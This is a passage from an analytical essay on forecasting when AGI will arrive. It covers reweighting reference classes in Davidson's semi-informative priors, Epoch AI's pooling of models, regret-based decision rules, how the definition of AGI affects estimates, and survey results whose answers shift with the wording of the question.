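However, if a forecaster is unsure which class is right, the geometric mean does not give the probability they should assign. If one class implied that AGI was impossible, its first-trial probability would be zero, and so would the geometric mean, however small that class's weight. A critic in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum post that used a geometric mean to estimate the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, argued that this was the wrong way to average over different possible worlds. The same criticism applies here if each class describes a different way the world might be. Reweighting is then the right rule, provided that the forecaster accepts the starting weights.

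### Why fixed weights lead to contradictions

An appendix to Davidson's report explains why fixed weights are not better than updated ones, although he at first thought that updating was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. In one example, a red button may or may not work. If it works, each press has a 50% chance of making a popping sound; otherwise it never makes one. Alex gives each possibility a weight of 50% and never changes it.

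Alex must think there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound. But before each press, Alex also puts the chance of a sound at 25%, which is half of 50%. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75³, or 42%. So Alex thinks a sound is more likely in the first three presses (58%) than at any time (50%).

Someone with these beliefs will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. Alex would pay about £58 for a ticket that pays £100 if the button sounds within three presses, and would sell for £50 a ticket that pays £100 if it ever sounds. Alex then loses about £8 if the button sounds within three presses or never sounds, and about £108 if it first sounds later.

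The contradiction disappears if Alex lowers the weight on a working button after each silent press. It should fall to a third after one silent press and a fifth after two. The chances of a sound on the first, second and third presses, if all earlier presses were silent, are then 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, which give a 44% chance of a sound within three presses. Alex gets the same answer by multiplying the initial weight of 1/2 by the 7/8 chance that a working button would sound within three presses.

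Forecasts of AGI have the same problem, which gets worse over longer periods. With equal, fixed weights on the three classes above, averaging their forecasts gives a 20.7% chance of AGI between 2021 and the end of 2100. Averaging their chances for each year and then combining the years gives 22.4%. With reweighting, both methods give 15.8%.

Reweighting matters most when some of the estimates are very high. Davidson finds that with equal starting weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, reweighting lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. When he adds an equally weighted estimate of 1/10, reweighting lowers the chance from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to 7%.

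The possibility that AGI can't be built can be included as another reference class. Suppose it starts with a 20% weight and the rest goes to a single first-trial probability. Raising that probability from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%, because 64 years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility if AGI was expected to be easier to build. At 1/10, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 67%. Davidson considers such a large change implausible and takes it as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

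A late regime start-time keeps an estimate from losing weight for earlier failures to develop AGI. Davidson combined the central calendar-year estimate with one based on the computing power of evolution, which starts counting failures only shortly before 2020. Reweighting raised the weight on the evolutionary estimate from 50% to 55%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 14%. The late start is reasonable if AI systems before that point had no chance of becoming AGI. If they had some chance, it leaves out failures that should count against a bold estimate.

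If 2026 ends without AGI, the weight on 1/50 will have fallen by less than one percentage point since 2021. For someone who agrees with Huang that AGI arrived in 2026, the weights instead shift towards the boldest class, to 58% on 1/50, 37% on 1/300 and 5% on 1/3000. That person no longer needs a forecast of AGI, but could use the new weights to forecast the next ambitious technology.

### Disagreement between classes

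A forecaster unsure how to choose between very different classes can use fewer virtual successes, so that past failures count for more. Reweighting the classes has much the same effect. In the worked example, the average chance of success in the next year falls from 1/127 to 1/350 after 64 failures. A single estimate that started at 1/127 with one virtual success would fall only to 1/191. To fall to 1/350, it would need about 0.29 virtual successes, below Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1.

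If a forecaster reweights several classes and also lowers the number of virtual successes because those classes disagree, they count the disagreement twice. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's version of the report estimates how much this matters. With half a virtual success, a century of failure lowers a single estimate of 1/300 to 1/500. If the forecaster instead starts with equal weight on 1/200 and 1/600, which average 1/300, the same century of failure lowers the combined estimate to 1/550. Using 0.65 virtual successes instead of 0.5 brings the combined estimate back to 1/500.

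That correction is small because 1/200 and 1/600 are close together. It would be larger for classes as far apart as 1/50 and 1/3000. Each class should still include some allowance for uncertainty because its members also differ in difficulty.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Pooling rules treat each class as a separate piece of evidence, but classes often overlap. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example adds a fourth class, ambitious goals in physics. Its members already belong to the class that gave 1/50, and it gives 1/50 as well. With four equal weights, the plain average of the forecasts rises from 5.7% to 7.4%, and the reweighted forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.5%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new. The forecaster could sensibly split one class's weight between the two versions, but most overlaps are only partial, which makes it hard to decide how much weight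 to remove.

Davidson's reference classes overlap. Electrification and the digital computer are on the list of ambitious technologies, and a generous reader would also count them among the developments that transformed society. That reader would then use the same two successes both to estimate how often fields reach their goals and to raise the upper limit on how often society is transformed.

The failure to build AGI can also be counted twice. Davidson warns that the starting weights must not take it into account. Someone who gives little weight to 1/50 because AGI didn't arrive in the twentieth century, and then reweights for 64 years of failure, counts the twentieth-century failure twice. This is hard to avoid because everyone choosing the weights knows that AGI wasn't built in those years.

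The growth of AI research can also be counted twice. Davidson's estimate rises when trials are measured in researcher-years because of this growth, but a forecaster may have already chosen a high first-trial probability because AI was likely to attract many researchers. Davidson advises anyone who did this to give more weight to calendar-year trials.

### Eight people weigh five models

Epoch AI applied explicit weights to a wider set of forecasts, including some that use evidence about AI progress. Eight members of its staff judged how likely it was that each model's assumptions and method were essentially accurate. Epoch AI averaged their weights and used them to pool the models:

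| Model | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate of the computing power needed | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| The rate of important insights in AI | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

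The pooled probability was 27% by 2050. Epoch AI fitted smooth curves to the forecasts before pooling them, so pooling the rounded figures in the table gives 29% instead.

Colleagues at one organisation, looking at the same five models, disagreed a great deal about the weights. Using the table's last column, the staff member with the most confidence in Cotra's model would get about 41% by 2050, and the one with the least would get 16%. Epoch AI warns that the pooled dates are even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights. For the probability by 2050, though, the weights seem to matter more. Keeping the average weights but taking a geometric mean of the odds lowers 29% only to 24%. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.)

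Epoch AI used an ordinary weighted average for the models because they start from different assumptions. If exactly one model's assumptions are true, the overall probability is the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its assumptions are true. That argument works for the red button, which either works or doesn't. It works less well for Cotra's and Davidson's models, which aren't really alternatives, since evidence such as Cotra's is meant to update Davidson's prior. Davidson's compute estimate also uses parts of Cotra's draft report, including its forecast of computing prices and its figure for the computing power of evolution, so averaging the two models counts some of Cotra's assumptions twice.

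Epoch AI pooled five judgement-based forecasts separately, using the geometric mean of the odds, and got 57% by 2050. It chose a different rule because these forecasters had already considered all the evidence they knew of. But much of that evidence was the same. Cotra's personal forecast updates the model in the table, and Holden Karnofsky's draws on several of the models, yet the two together received 29% of the weight. Keeping the judgements separate from the models at least prevented this overlap from affecting a combined total.

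Epoch AI also warns that the forecasts define their targets differently. A weighted average of their probabilities is therefore not the probability of any one of the events they predict. The brain simulation model forecasts when simulating a brain will become feasible, and the economic growth model starts from the date of the next big acceleration. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters whose judgement received the largest weight in its group, forecast a system that could pass a demanding test of human-like conversation.

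### Does one number hide too much?

Joseph Halpern, the computer scientist who objected to single probabilities, accepted that Davidson's estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single number. His objection was that a single number leaves out how confident you are in it. You would give heads a probability of 1/2 if you knew a coin was fair, and also, by symmetry, if you had no idea how it was biased, but you would be more confident in the number for the fair coin. Averaging with a hyperprior discards this difference.

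In the worked example, the forecaster with three classes also ends up with the same chance of AGI by 2036, 4.2%, as someone who settled on 1/300 and never considered the other two. That single number hides the range of the first forecaster's classes, which runs from 0.5% to 12.4%. The two forecasts also differ for AGI by 2100, at 15.8% for the first forecaster and 18.1% for the second.

Hájek and Strasser thought that a draft estimate of 7.3% should not have included a decimal place when its inputs were so vague, and that the report needed a wider range. They also suggested that the evidence might not justify any precise probability. On that view, a reader who picked an exact figure within a range from 1% to 18% would still be claiming too much.

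Halpern himself proposed keeping the whole set of probability distributions, with a weight on each, and using the set to make decisions. The usual advice is to maximise *expected utility*, the average value of an action's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which requires a single distribution. Halpern preferred to minimise *weighted regret*. Regret is how much less an action achieves than the best available action would have. The decision-maker works out each action's expected regret under every distribution, multiplies it by that distribution's weight, and chooses the action whose largest result is smallest. The weights change with the evidence, as in a hyperprior, and if one distribution comes to hold all the weight, the rule gives the same answer as maximising expected utility.

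Davidson replied that the report combined the distributions because it began with the simplest version of the analysis. Comparing decision rules would have meant specifying what people could do about AGI and how much each outcome was worth. Davidson agreed that this would be useful and offered a small example, in which a funder decides whether to invest in AI safety research. The payoffs are:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
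|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the funder has five equally weighted distributions, four in which AGI is far away and one in which it is near. The expected utility of investing is 3/5, compared with 1 for not investing, so a funder who maximises expected utility does not invest. The largest regret from investing is 1, if AGI turns out to be far away, and the largest regret from not investing is 3 − 1 = 2, if it turns out to be near. A funder who minimises the largest regret therefore invests.

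The example also shows that the regret rule is less vulnerable to double counting. If the four distributions that agree were copies of one, a careful funder would remove three of them. The chance that AGI is near would then rise from a fifth to a half, the expected utility of investing would rise to 1.5, and the first funder would change their decision. The regret calculation wouldn't change, as long as the remaining distributions kept equal weights, because it depends only on the worst case. The drawback is that one extreme distribution can determine the decision, so the result depends heavily on which distributions the funder admits and how little weight the extreme ones get.

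With the three reference classes, the two rules lead to different choices less often than Davidson's example might suggest. Suppose that a precaution costs one unit and prevents a loss of 22 units if AGI arrives by 2036. At a probability of 4.2%, the expected saving is 0.92 units, which is less than the cost, so the precaution fails the expected-utility rule. If AGI arrives, the regret from having skipped the precaution is 21 units. Under the class that started from 1/50, the expected regret is 12.4% of 21, or 2.6, which comes to 0.51 when multiplied by the class's weight of 0.194. The largest weighted regret from taking the precaution is 0.44, under the class that started from 1/3000, so the precaution passes the regret rule. The rules lead to different choices only if the loss is between about 19 and 24 units. The precaution fails both rules for smaller losses and passes both for larger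 ones.

Halpern also worried about considerations that nobody had thought of, arguing that ten clever people would probably come up with factors missing from the report, such as a government hostile to AI research or a country that attacks a rival on the verge of building AGI. Davidson accepted this and described the report as one perspective on when AGI will arrive. Keeping a weighted set of distributions doesn't solve the problem, because it can only include possibilities someone has considered. A forecaster can reserve some weight for the unknown, but must then guess how much to reserve and what probability of AGI to assign to it.

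## Does the estimate change when the definition of AGI changes?

Davidson's judgements all concern programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Many people define AGI differently and need to know whether estimates such as 4.2% or 8% by 2036 still apply.

Davidson expects that a small change in the definition would probably leave the estimates unchanged, and Open Philanthropy's version of the report lists this among the weaknesses of the approach. The first-trial probability comes from subjective judgements about vague ideas, such as how ambitious a technology is, so someone making those judgements might well give the same answers even if a new definition made AGI slightly harder to achieve.

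In an appendix, Davidson considers two larger changes to the definition, replacing AGI with an AI that plays chess like a grandmaster or with a superintelligent AI. It would be a problem if the approach gave both of them the same probability as AGI. The formula is the same in all three cases, so any difference has to come from the inputs, mainly the first-trial probability and the initial weight on impossibility. Davidson thinks the choice of reference classes would change these inputs somewhat. A chess program would not transform society, so the upper limit from the class of transformative technologies would no longer apply. The class of feasible technologies that a field is trying to build would be less relevant to superintelligence than to AGI, which would weaken the case for a high estimate. Both adjustments go in the right direction, but Davidson concedes that their size would be highly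 subjective, even for changes this large.

Chess illustrates how subjective it is to adjust the first-trial probability for an easier or harder goal. Computers could play at grandmaster level by 1997 at the latest, 41 years after the Dartmouth conference. A first-trial probability of 1/300 would have implied a 41/340, or 12%, chance of success within that time. An even chance would have required a first-trial probability of 1/42, about seven times as high. A forecaster in 1956 would surely have considered chess easier than AGI, but it is hard to see how the reference classes could have shown whether it was twice or twenty times as easy.

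### Two reasons for a stable estimate

An estimate may stay the same under a new definition because the two milestones arrive close together. If programs that equal people at 95% of cognitive tasks are only a few months away from equalling them at 99%, the same forecast can serve for both. But the estimate may also stay the same because the method is too coarse to register the difference, just as bathroom scales may not register a glass of water you've drunk. People could call the estimate "robust" in either case, but it would be a good forecast under both definitions only if the milestones were close. Davidson's claim is about the coarseness of the judgements and doesn't imply that the milestones are close.

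Suppose that a new definition makes AGI 20% harder, in the sense that the first-trial probability should fall from 1/300 to 1/360. With calendar-year trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of

16/(N + 79),

so the forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.6%. That drop is less than a tenth as wide as the range from 1.6% to 8.9% that Davidson's factor of three either way allows. Someone who settled on 1/300 after looking at such rough evidence could hardly insist that the right figure wasn't 1/360.

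The forecaster can still work out the effect of the new definition, because any error in the starting figure applies to both versions:

| Original first-trial probability | AGI by 2036, original definition | AGI by 2036, definition 20% harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 1/900 | 1.6% | 1.4% |

Whichever figure is right, the harder definition lowers the forecast by 10% to 16% of its value. This difference is small enough that a forecaster who judges each definition from scratch could easily give the harder one a higher probability by accident, so it makes sense to choose a first-trial probability for one definition and adjust it for the others.

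### A stricter milestone can't be more likely

If reaching one milestone guarantees that another has also been reached, the first can't be more likely than the second to arrive by any given date. Davidson relies on this rule of probability when arguing that AGI must be less likely than transformative developments in general. The rule also makes it inconsistent to give AGI a 4% chance by 2036 while giving a 6% chance by the same date to the stricter milestone of machines that do all mental and physical work at human cost.

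The rule gives the direction of the difference but not its size, which depends on how long the stricter milestone takes to follow the looser one. The next table shows how much a fixed delay would matter if the looser milestone had a first-trial probability of 1/300 and neither had been reached by the end of 2020:

| Delay between the milestones | Stricter milestone by 2036 | Stricter milestone by 2100 |
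|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 18.1% |
| 1 year | 4.0% | 17.9% |
| 5 years | 2.9% | 17.1% |
| 10 years | 1.6% | 16.2% |

A one-year delay makes almost no difference. A ten-year delay lowers the forecast for 2036 as much as dividing the first-trial probability by three, but has only a modest effect on the forecast for 2100. Definitions therefore matter most for short-range forecasts. Someone with good reason to expect short delays could use one estimate for several definitions, but that reason would have to come from evidence about how AI systems improve, which Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't have.

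A milestone that sounds stricter than AGI does not always entail it. A superintelligent machine that cost a million dollars an hour to run, for example, would fail Davidson's cost condition. The rule also applies only to the chance of reaching a milestone *by* a date, not to the chance of first reaching it *in* a particular year. In 1998, a computer could not become the first to beat the world chess champion, because one had already done so, but there was still some chance of AGI that year.

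### The parts of a definition

Definitions of AGI differ in several ways. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by their performance and the range of tasks they can do. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), requires an AI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It distinguishes AGI from *Replacement AI*, which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

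| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Virtually any cognitive task | Any human | No more than a human | Excluded |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" level | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Median skilled adult | None | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas of cognition | Well-educated adult | None | Excluded |
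| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None | Not mentioned |
| Replacement AI | Almost all tasks | Better than humans | Cheaper than humans | Included |

"Virtually any" is perhaps the vaguest part of Davidson's definition, since it doesn't specify how many tasks a system may fail. The exceptions could matter a lot to someone who knows which independent tasks are still unfinished and applies Laplace's rule to each. With two such tasks left, Open Philanthropy's version of the report puts the chance of AGI at 4% by 2036 and 37% by 2120. With one left, it is 20% and 61%. If "virtually any" allows researchers to ignore one of the two tasks, the forecast for 2036 rises fivefold. The isolated forecaster's estimate would not change at all, but only because they don't know which tasks are left.

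"As well as any human" could refer to an ordinary person or to the best person at each task. No individual meets the stricter standard, because nobody is the world's best mathematician, novelist and tax lawyer at once. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly avoid such a "superhuman aggregate" of everyone's skills. AI can meet the looser standard long before the stricter one. A chess program first beat a human in a tournament game in 1967, thirty years before Deep Blue beat the world champion. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, only five months later, but this was a much smaller step because the European champion was already a professional.

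Davidson's definition also leaves open how reliably the programs must succeed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reports that GPT-6 Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half of the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time. The time would presumably be shorter still for an employer who needed a success rate of 99%.

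The effect of the cost condition is easier to estimate. Suppose a system can do everything Davidson requires, but at a hundred times the human cost. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the system will qualify as AGI two years later. If the cost halves each year, it will take almost seven years. A two-year delay lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.7%, and a seven-year delay lowers it to 2.4%. "The human cost" is also ambiguous, since a lawyer in New York charges far more than one in Nairobi.

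Whether the definition includes physical work probably makes a bigger difference. Elon Musk has predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do all digital work independently, meaning every task that doesn't require physically changing the world. Even if he is right, Replacement AI would not yet exist, because it would also have to mend roofs and care for patients. Such capable programs might speed up robot development, but someone would still have to build the robots in very large numbers.

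A definition can also require that people use the technology. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical capability, deployment in the economy and transformation of society, three targets that forecasters often confuse. All three definitions that exclude physical work concern capability. Survey respondents expected the full automation of labour to come decades after machines could do every task.

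Finally, a definition has to specify what counts as the system. Under Davidson's definition, the abilities of different programs can be combined. AGI Society asked whether GPT-6 Astra itself was AGI, so it didn't credit Astra with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which came from a more capable internal model. A single model's performance also depends on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. If external memory counts as part of the system, Astra is a much better learner than it would otherwise seem.

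### How *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI* measure progress

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately, because a pocket calculator can be superhuman at one thing without being general. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT and its main rivals as Emerging AGI and suggested that Competent AGI was closest to what many people meant by AGI.

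The ladder helps forecasters because each level entails the ones below it, so a higher level can't be more probable than a lower one. But Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks, leaving them to a future benchmark that people would keep updating. Without an agreed list, two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a system is better than the median skilled adult at "most" cognitive tasks.

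Hendrycks and colleagues do specify tasks. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed to classify human mental abilities based on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten areas suited to a system without a body, weight each at 10%, and count a score of 100% as AGI. The tests are mostly simple for people and include listing uses for a pencil, finding the way through a maze, mentally rotating a shape and recalling the gist of a story.

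| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

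These are still the latest published scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists no newer model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared in November 2026, uses the same figures. GPT-5 is well over a year old, so its score is weak evidence of how close the best current systems are to AGI.

The totals depend on weighting the ten areas equally, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one option. Doubling the weight on long-term memory storage would lower GPT-5's score to 52%, while doubling the weights on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise it to 66%. The weights therefore affect how far away AGI appears to be. As long as every area has some weight, though, they don't affect when a system reaches 100% and counts as AGI, because that requires full marks in all ten.

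The choice of areas affects that date. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% about three and a half years after GPT-5's release, but long-term memory storage scored zero both times. A system with full marks everywhere else would score 90% and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, would still have a form of amnesia. They describe workarounds, such as giving a model a huge amount of text to hold in its working memory, as "capability contortions" and argue that these become too inefficient for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only whether the work gets done may reasonably reply that people also make up for bad memories by taking notes.

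Davidson's definition of AGI roughly entails Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human should also pass tests that a well-educated adult can pass, unless they fail on tasks that "virtually" exempts. AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it should therefore be at least as likely by 2036 as AGI as Davidson defines it. It could arrive much earlier, because their definition has no cost condition and doesn't require specialised professional skills. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that their score does not directly predict automation.

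### Has AGI already arrived?

Davidson's isolated forecaster learns once a year that nobody has built AGI, but whether that is true depends on the definition of AGI. In 2021 the choice of definition hardly mattered, because few people thought that AGI existed under any definition. It matters now because a looser definition may turn one of the past failures into a success, rather than only making future success a little more likely. Under that definition, AGI would already have arrived, and there would be no need to estimate the probability of its arrival.

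Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford were early to argue that AGI had already arrived. Their 2023 Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were far better, but ENIAC was already general. Agüera y Arcas made the same case to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, in September 2026. On this view, a system's generality depends on the range of things it can attempt, not on how well it does them. Language models acquired an open-ended range of abilities by learning to predict text, though nobody had directly trained them to have those abilities.

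Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal Nature, set a higher standard and reached the same conclusion. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their claim that "by reasonable standards" we already have generally intelligent artificial systems. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge people, from accumulating evidence rather than a single decisive test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

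1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Alan Turing's famous test requires.
2. Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues think that leading language models meet the first two tiers, and that the third isn't necessary because very few people meet it. They also think many features of human thought aren't essential to intelligence. This largely explains how they could call systems generally intelligent within months of GPT-5 scoring 57% on a test of AGI. The tiers Johnson describes don't include lasting memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as essential.

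*Turing cycles* (2026) replies that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. A student may be generally intelligent without being able to do almost every job, so a forecaster who uses AGI to mean machines that could replace most office workers learns little from evidence that a machine is intelligent in the student's sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, requires parity with a well-educated adult in every area and therefore concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fall short. That verdict relies on Hendrycks and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent support for them. The paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

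The claims that Huang and Brockman made about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are harder to assess, because neither defined AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word had become more of a spiritual concept for the company. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang had already announced AGI earlier in the year, citing the popularity of AI agents. Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang's commercial interest is a reason for caution but doesn't show that his claim is false.

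Others disagreed. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warned against treating even a near-perfect score on its test as proof of AGI. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. Ben Goertzel, who also helped popularise it, found that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. These objections apply to some definitions but not others. Davidson's definition doesn't limit how much a system can read while learning, and a program that could do everything Goertzel can, but faster, would come close to meeting it, at least if he were the human used for comparison.

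Huxiu's article argues more generally that the disagreement itself shows that AGI hasn't arrived, since nobody would dispute the real thing. That doesn't seem to follow, because people who use different definitions could keep disagreeing however capable the systems became, and someone who thinks AGI must be conscious might never accept that it had arrived. Persistent disagreement is better evidence that no system has yet met the strictest popular definitions.

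AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. Unless skilled people fail the tasks in the last two tests about as often, Astra doesn't meet Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires doing virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. The count of 70 failures by the end of 2026 therefore still seems right for Davidson's definition, but it is wrong for Agüera y Arcas's. For the Competent level of *Levels of AGI*, whether the count is right depends on which tasks one chooses.

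A forecaster who is unsure whether an existing system qualifies should include that doubt in the estimate. If q is the probability that one does, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, is

q + (1 − q) × 2.6%.

If the probability q that existing systems already meet the definition is 1%, the estimate rises from 2.6% to 3.6%. If q is 10%, it rises to 12%. Even a small chance that AGI already exists can therefore add more to the forecast than the next ten years of research. Making AGI 20% harder to achieve lowers the estimate only from 2.6% to 2.3%. The estimate is as stable as Davidson expected only if the change of definition doesn't affect whether existing systems count as AGI.

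Microsoft and OpenAI faced this problem in their contract. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that, under terms agreed in October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The panel's verdict could also have ended Microsoft's access to some of OpenAI's confidential research methods. In April 2026 the companies rewrote the agreement so that revenue sharing runs until 2030, whether or not anyone has built AGI by then.

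## How far do people's forecasts move with the wording of the milestone?

Davidson expected a small change in the definition of AGI not to change most estimates. Surveys can test this by giving two groups different descriptions of nearly the same milestone. The research group AI Impacts has done this with AI researchers, and the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of being reached differs by about 70 years between the two descriptions.

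### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues to take a survey, and 2,778 of them, or about 15%, took part (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these, 1,714 forecast when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Another 774 forecast the *full automation of labour*, defined as the point when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

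Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for tasks reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, while the one for occupations reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116.

The gap first appeared in the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, and it has never been smaller than in 2023:

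| Round | Respondents | Even odds, every task | Even odds, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of occupations should then be at least as likely by any date as full automation of tasks, but survey respondents give it a lower probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) recalculated both averages and found a 50% chance for occupations by 2110, slightly earlier than the published date. The average for tasks is 80% by the same year.

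Grace explains in *FAQ* that AI Impacts assigned people to questions at random. The two sets of answers therefore probably came from different people, and the difference between them doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. Random assignment also means that the two groups should have held much the same views on average, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. One possible cause is that only the people forecasting tasks had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption," so the others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. In 2047, the average forecast is 50% for tasks but still below 20% for occupations. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have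 to put the chance of one before 2047 above 60%, even if it would rule out automation completely, because a 40% chance of no disruption would lower the 50% forecast to 20%.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They had therefore just been thinking about the hardest occupations to automate, which determine when *all* occupations are automatable. Respondents who forecast "every task" didn't have to name the hardest task first, so they may have pictured fairly typical ones.

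In a 2024 preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two misreadings as further causes. People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The jobs respondents expected to be automated last give this only limited support, since they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), ahead of healthcare (56). People may also forecast when employers will adopt the machines, although they were told not to. That seems quite likely, because even Sarma and colleagues, in their review of AGI forecasting, describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

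The wording of the milestone has a large effect on estimates of the probability of AGI. Machines that could do every human job or every task would roughly meet Davidson's definition of AGI, so AGI should be at least as likely by 2047 as either milestone. Forecasts for one milestone imply that the chance of AGI by then is at least 50%, while forecasts for the other are compatible with a chance below 20%.

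Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for at least one of the milestones. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier one, and one gave both. Adamczewski therefore prefers to treat the two milestones as versions of one question. Doing so, along with some changes to the statistical method, gives even odds by 2073. Combining them makes it harder to quote whichever date suits an argument. But if the people asked about tasks and the people asked about occupations had different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

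These answers are also getting old. Grace led another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were using the 2023 round as the latest large survey. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Less than three years later, Alpöge used AI to refute the Jacobian conjecture.

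### Asking for a year or for a probability

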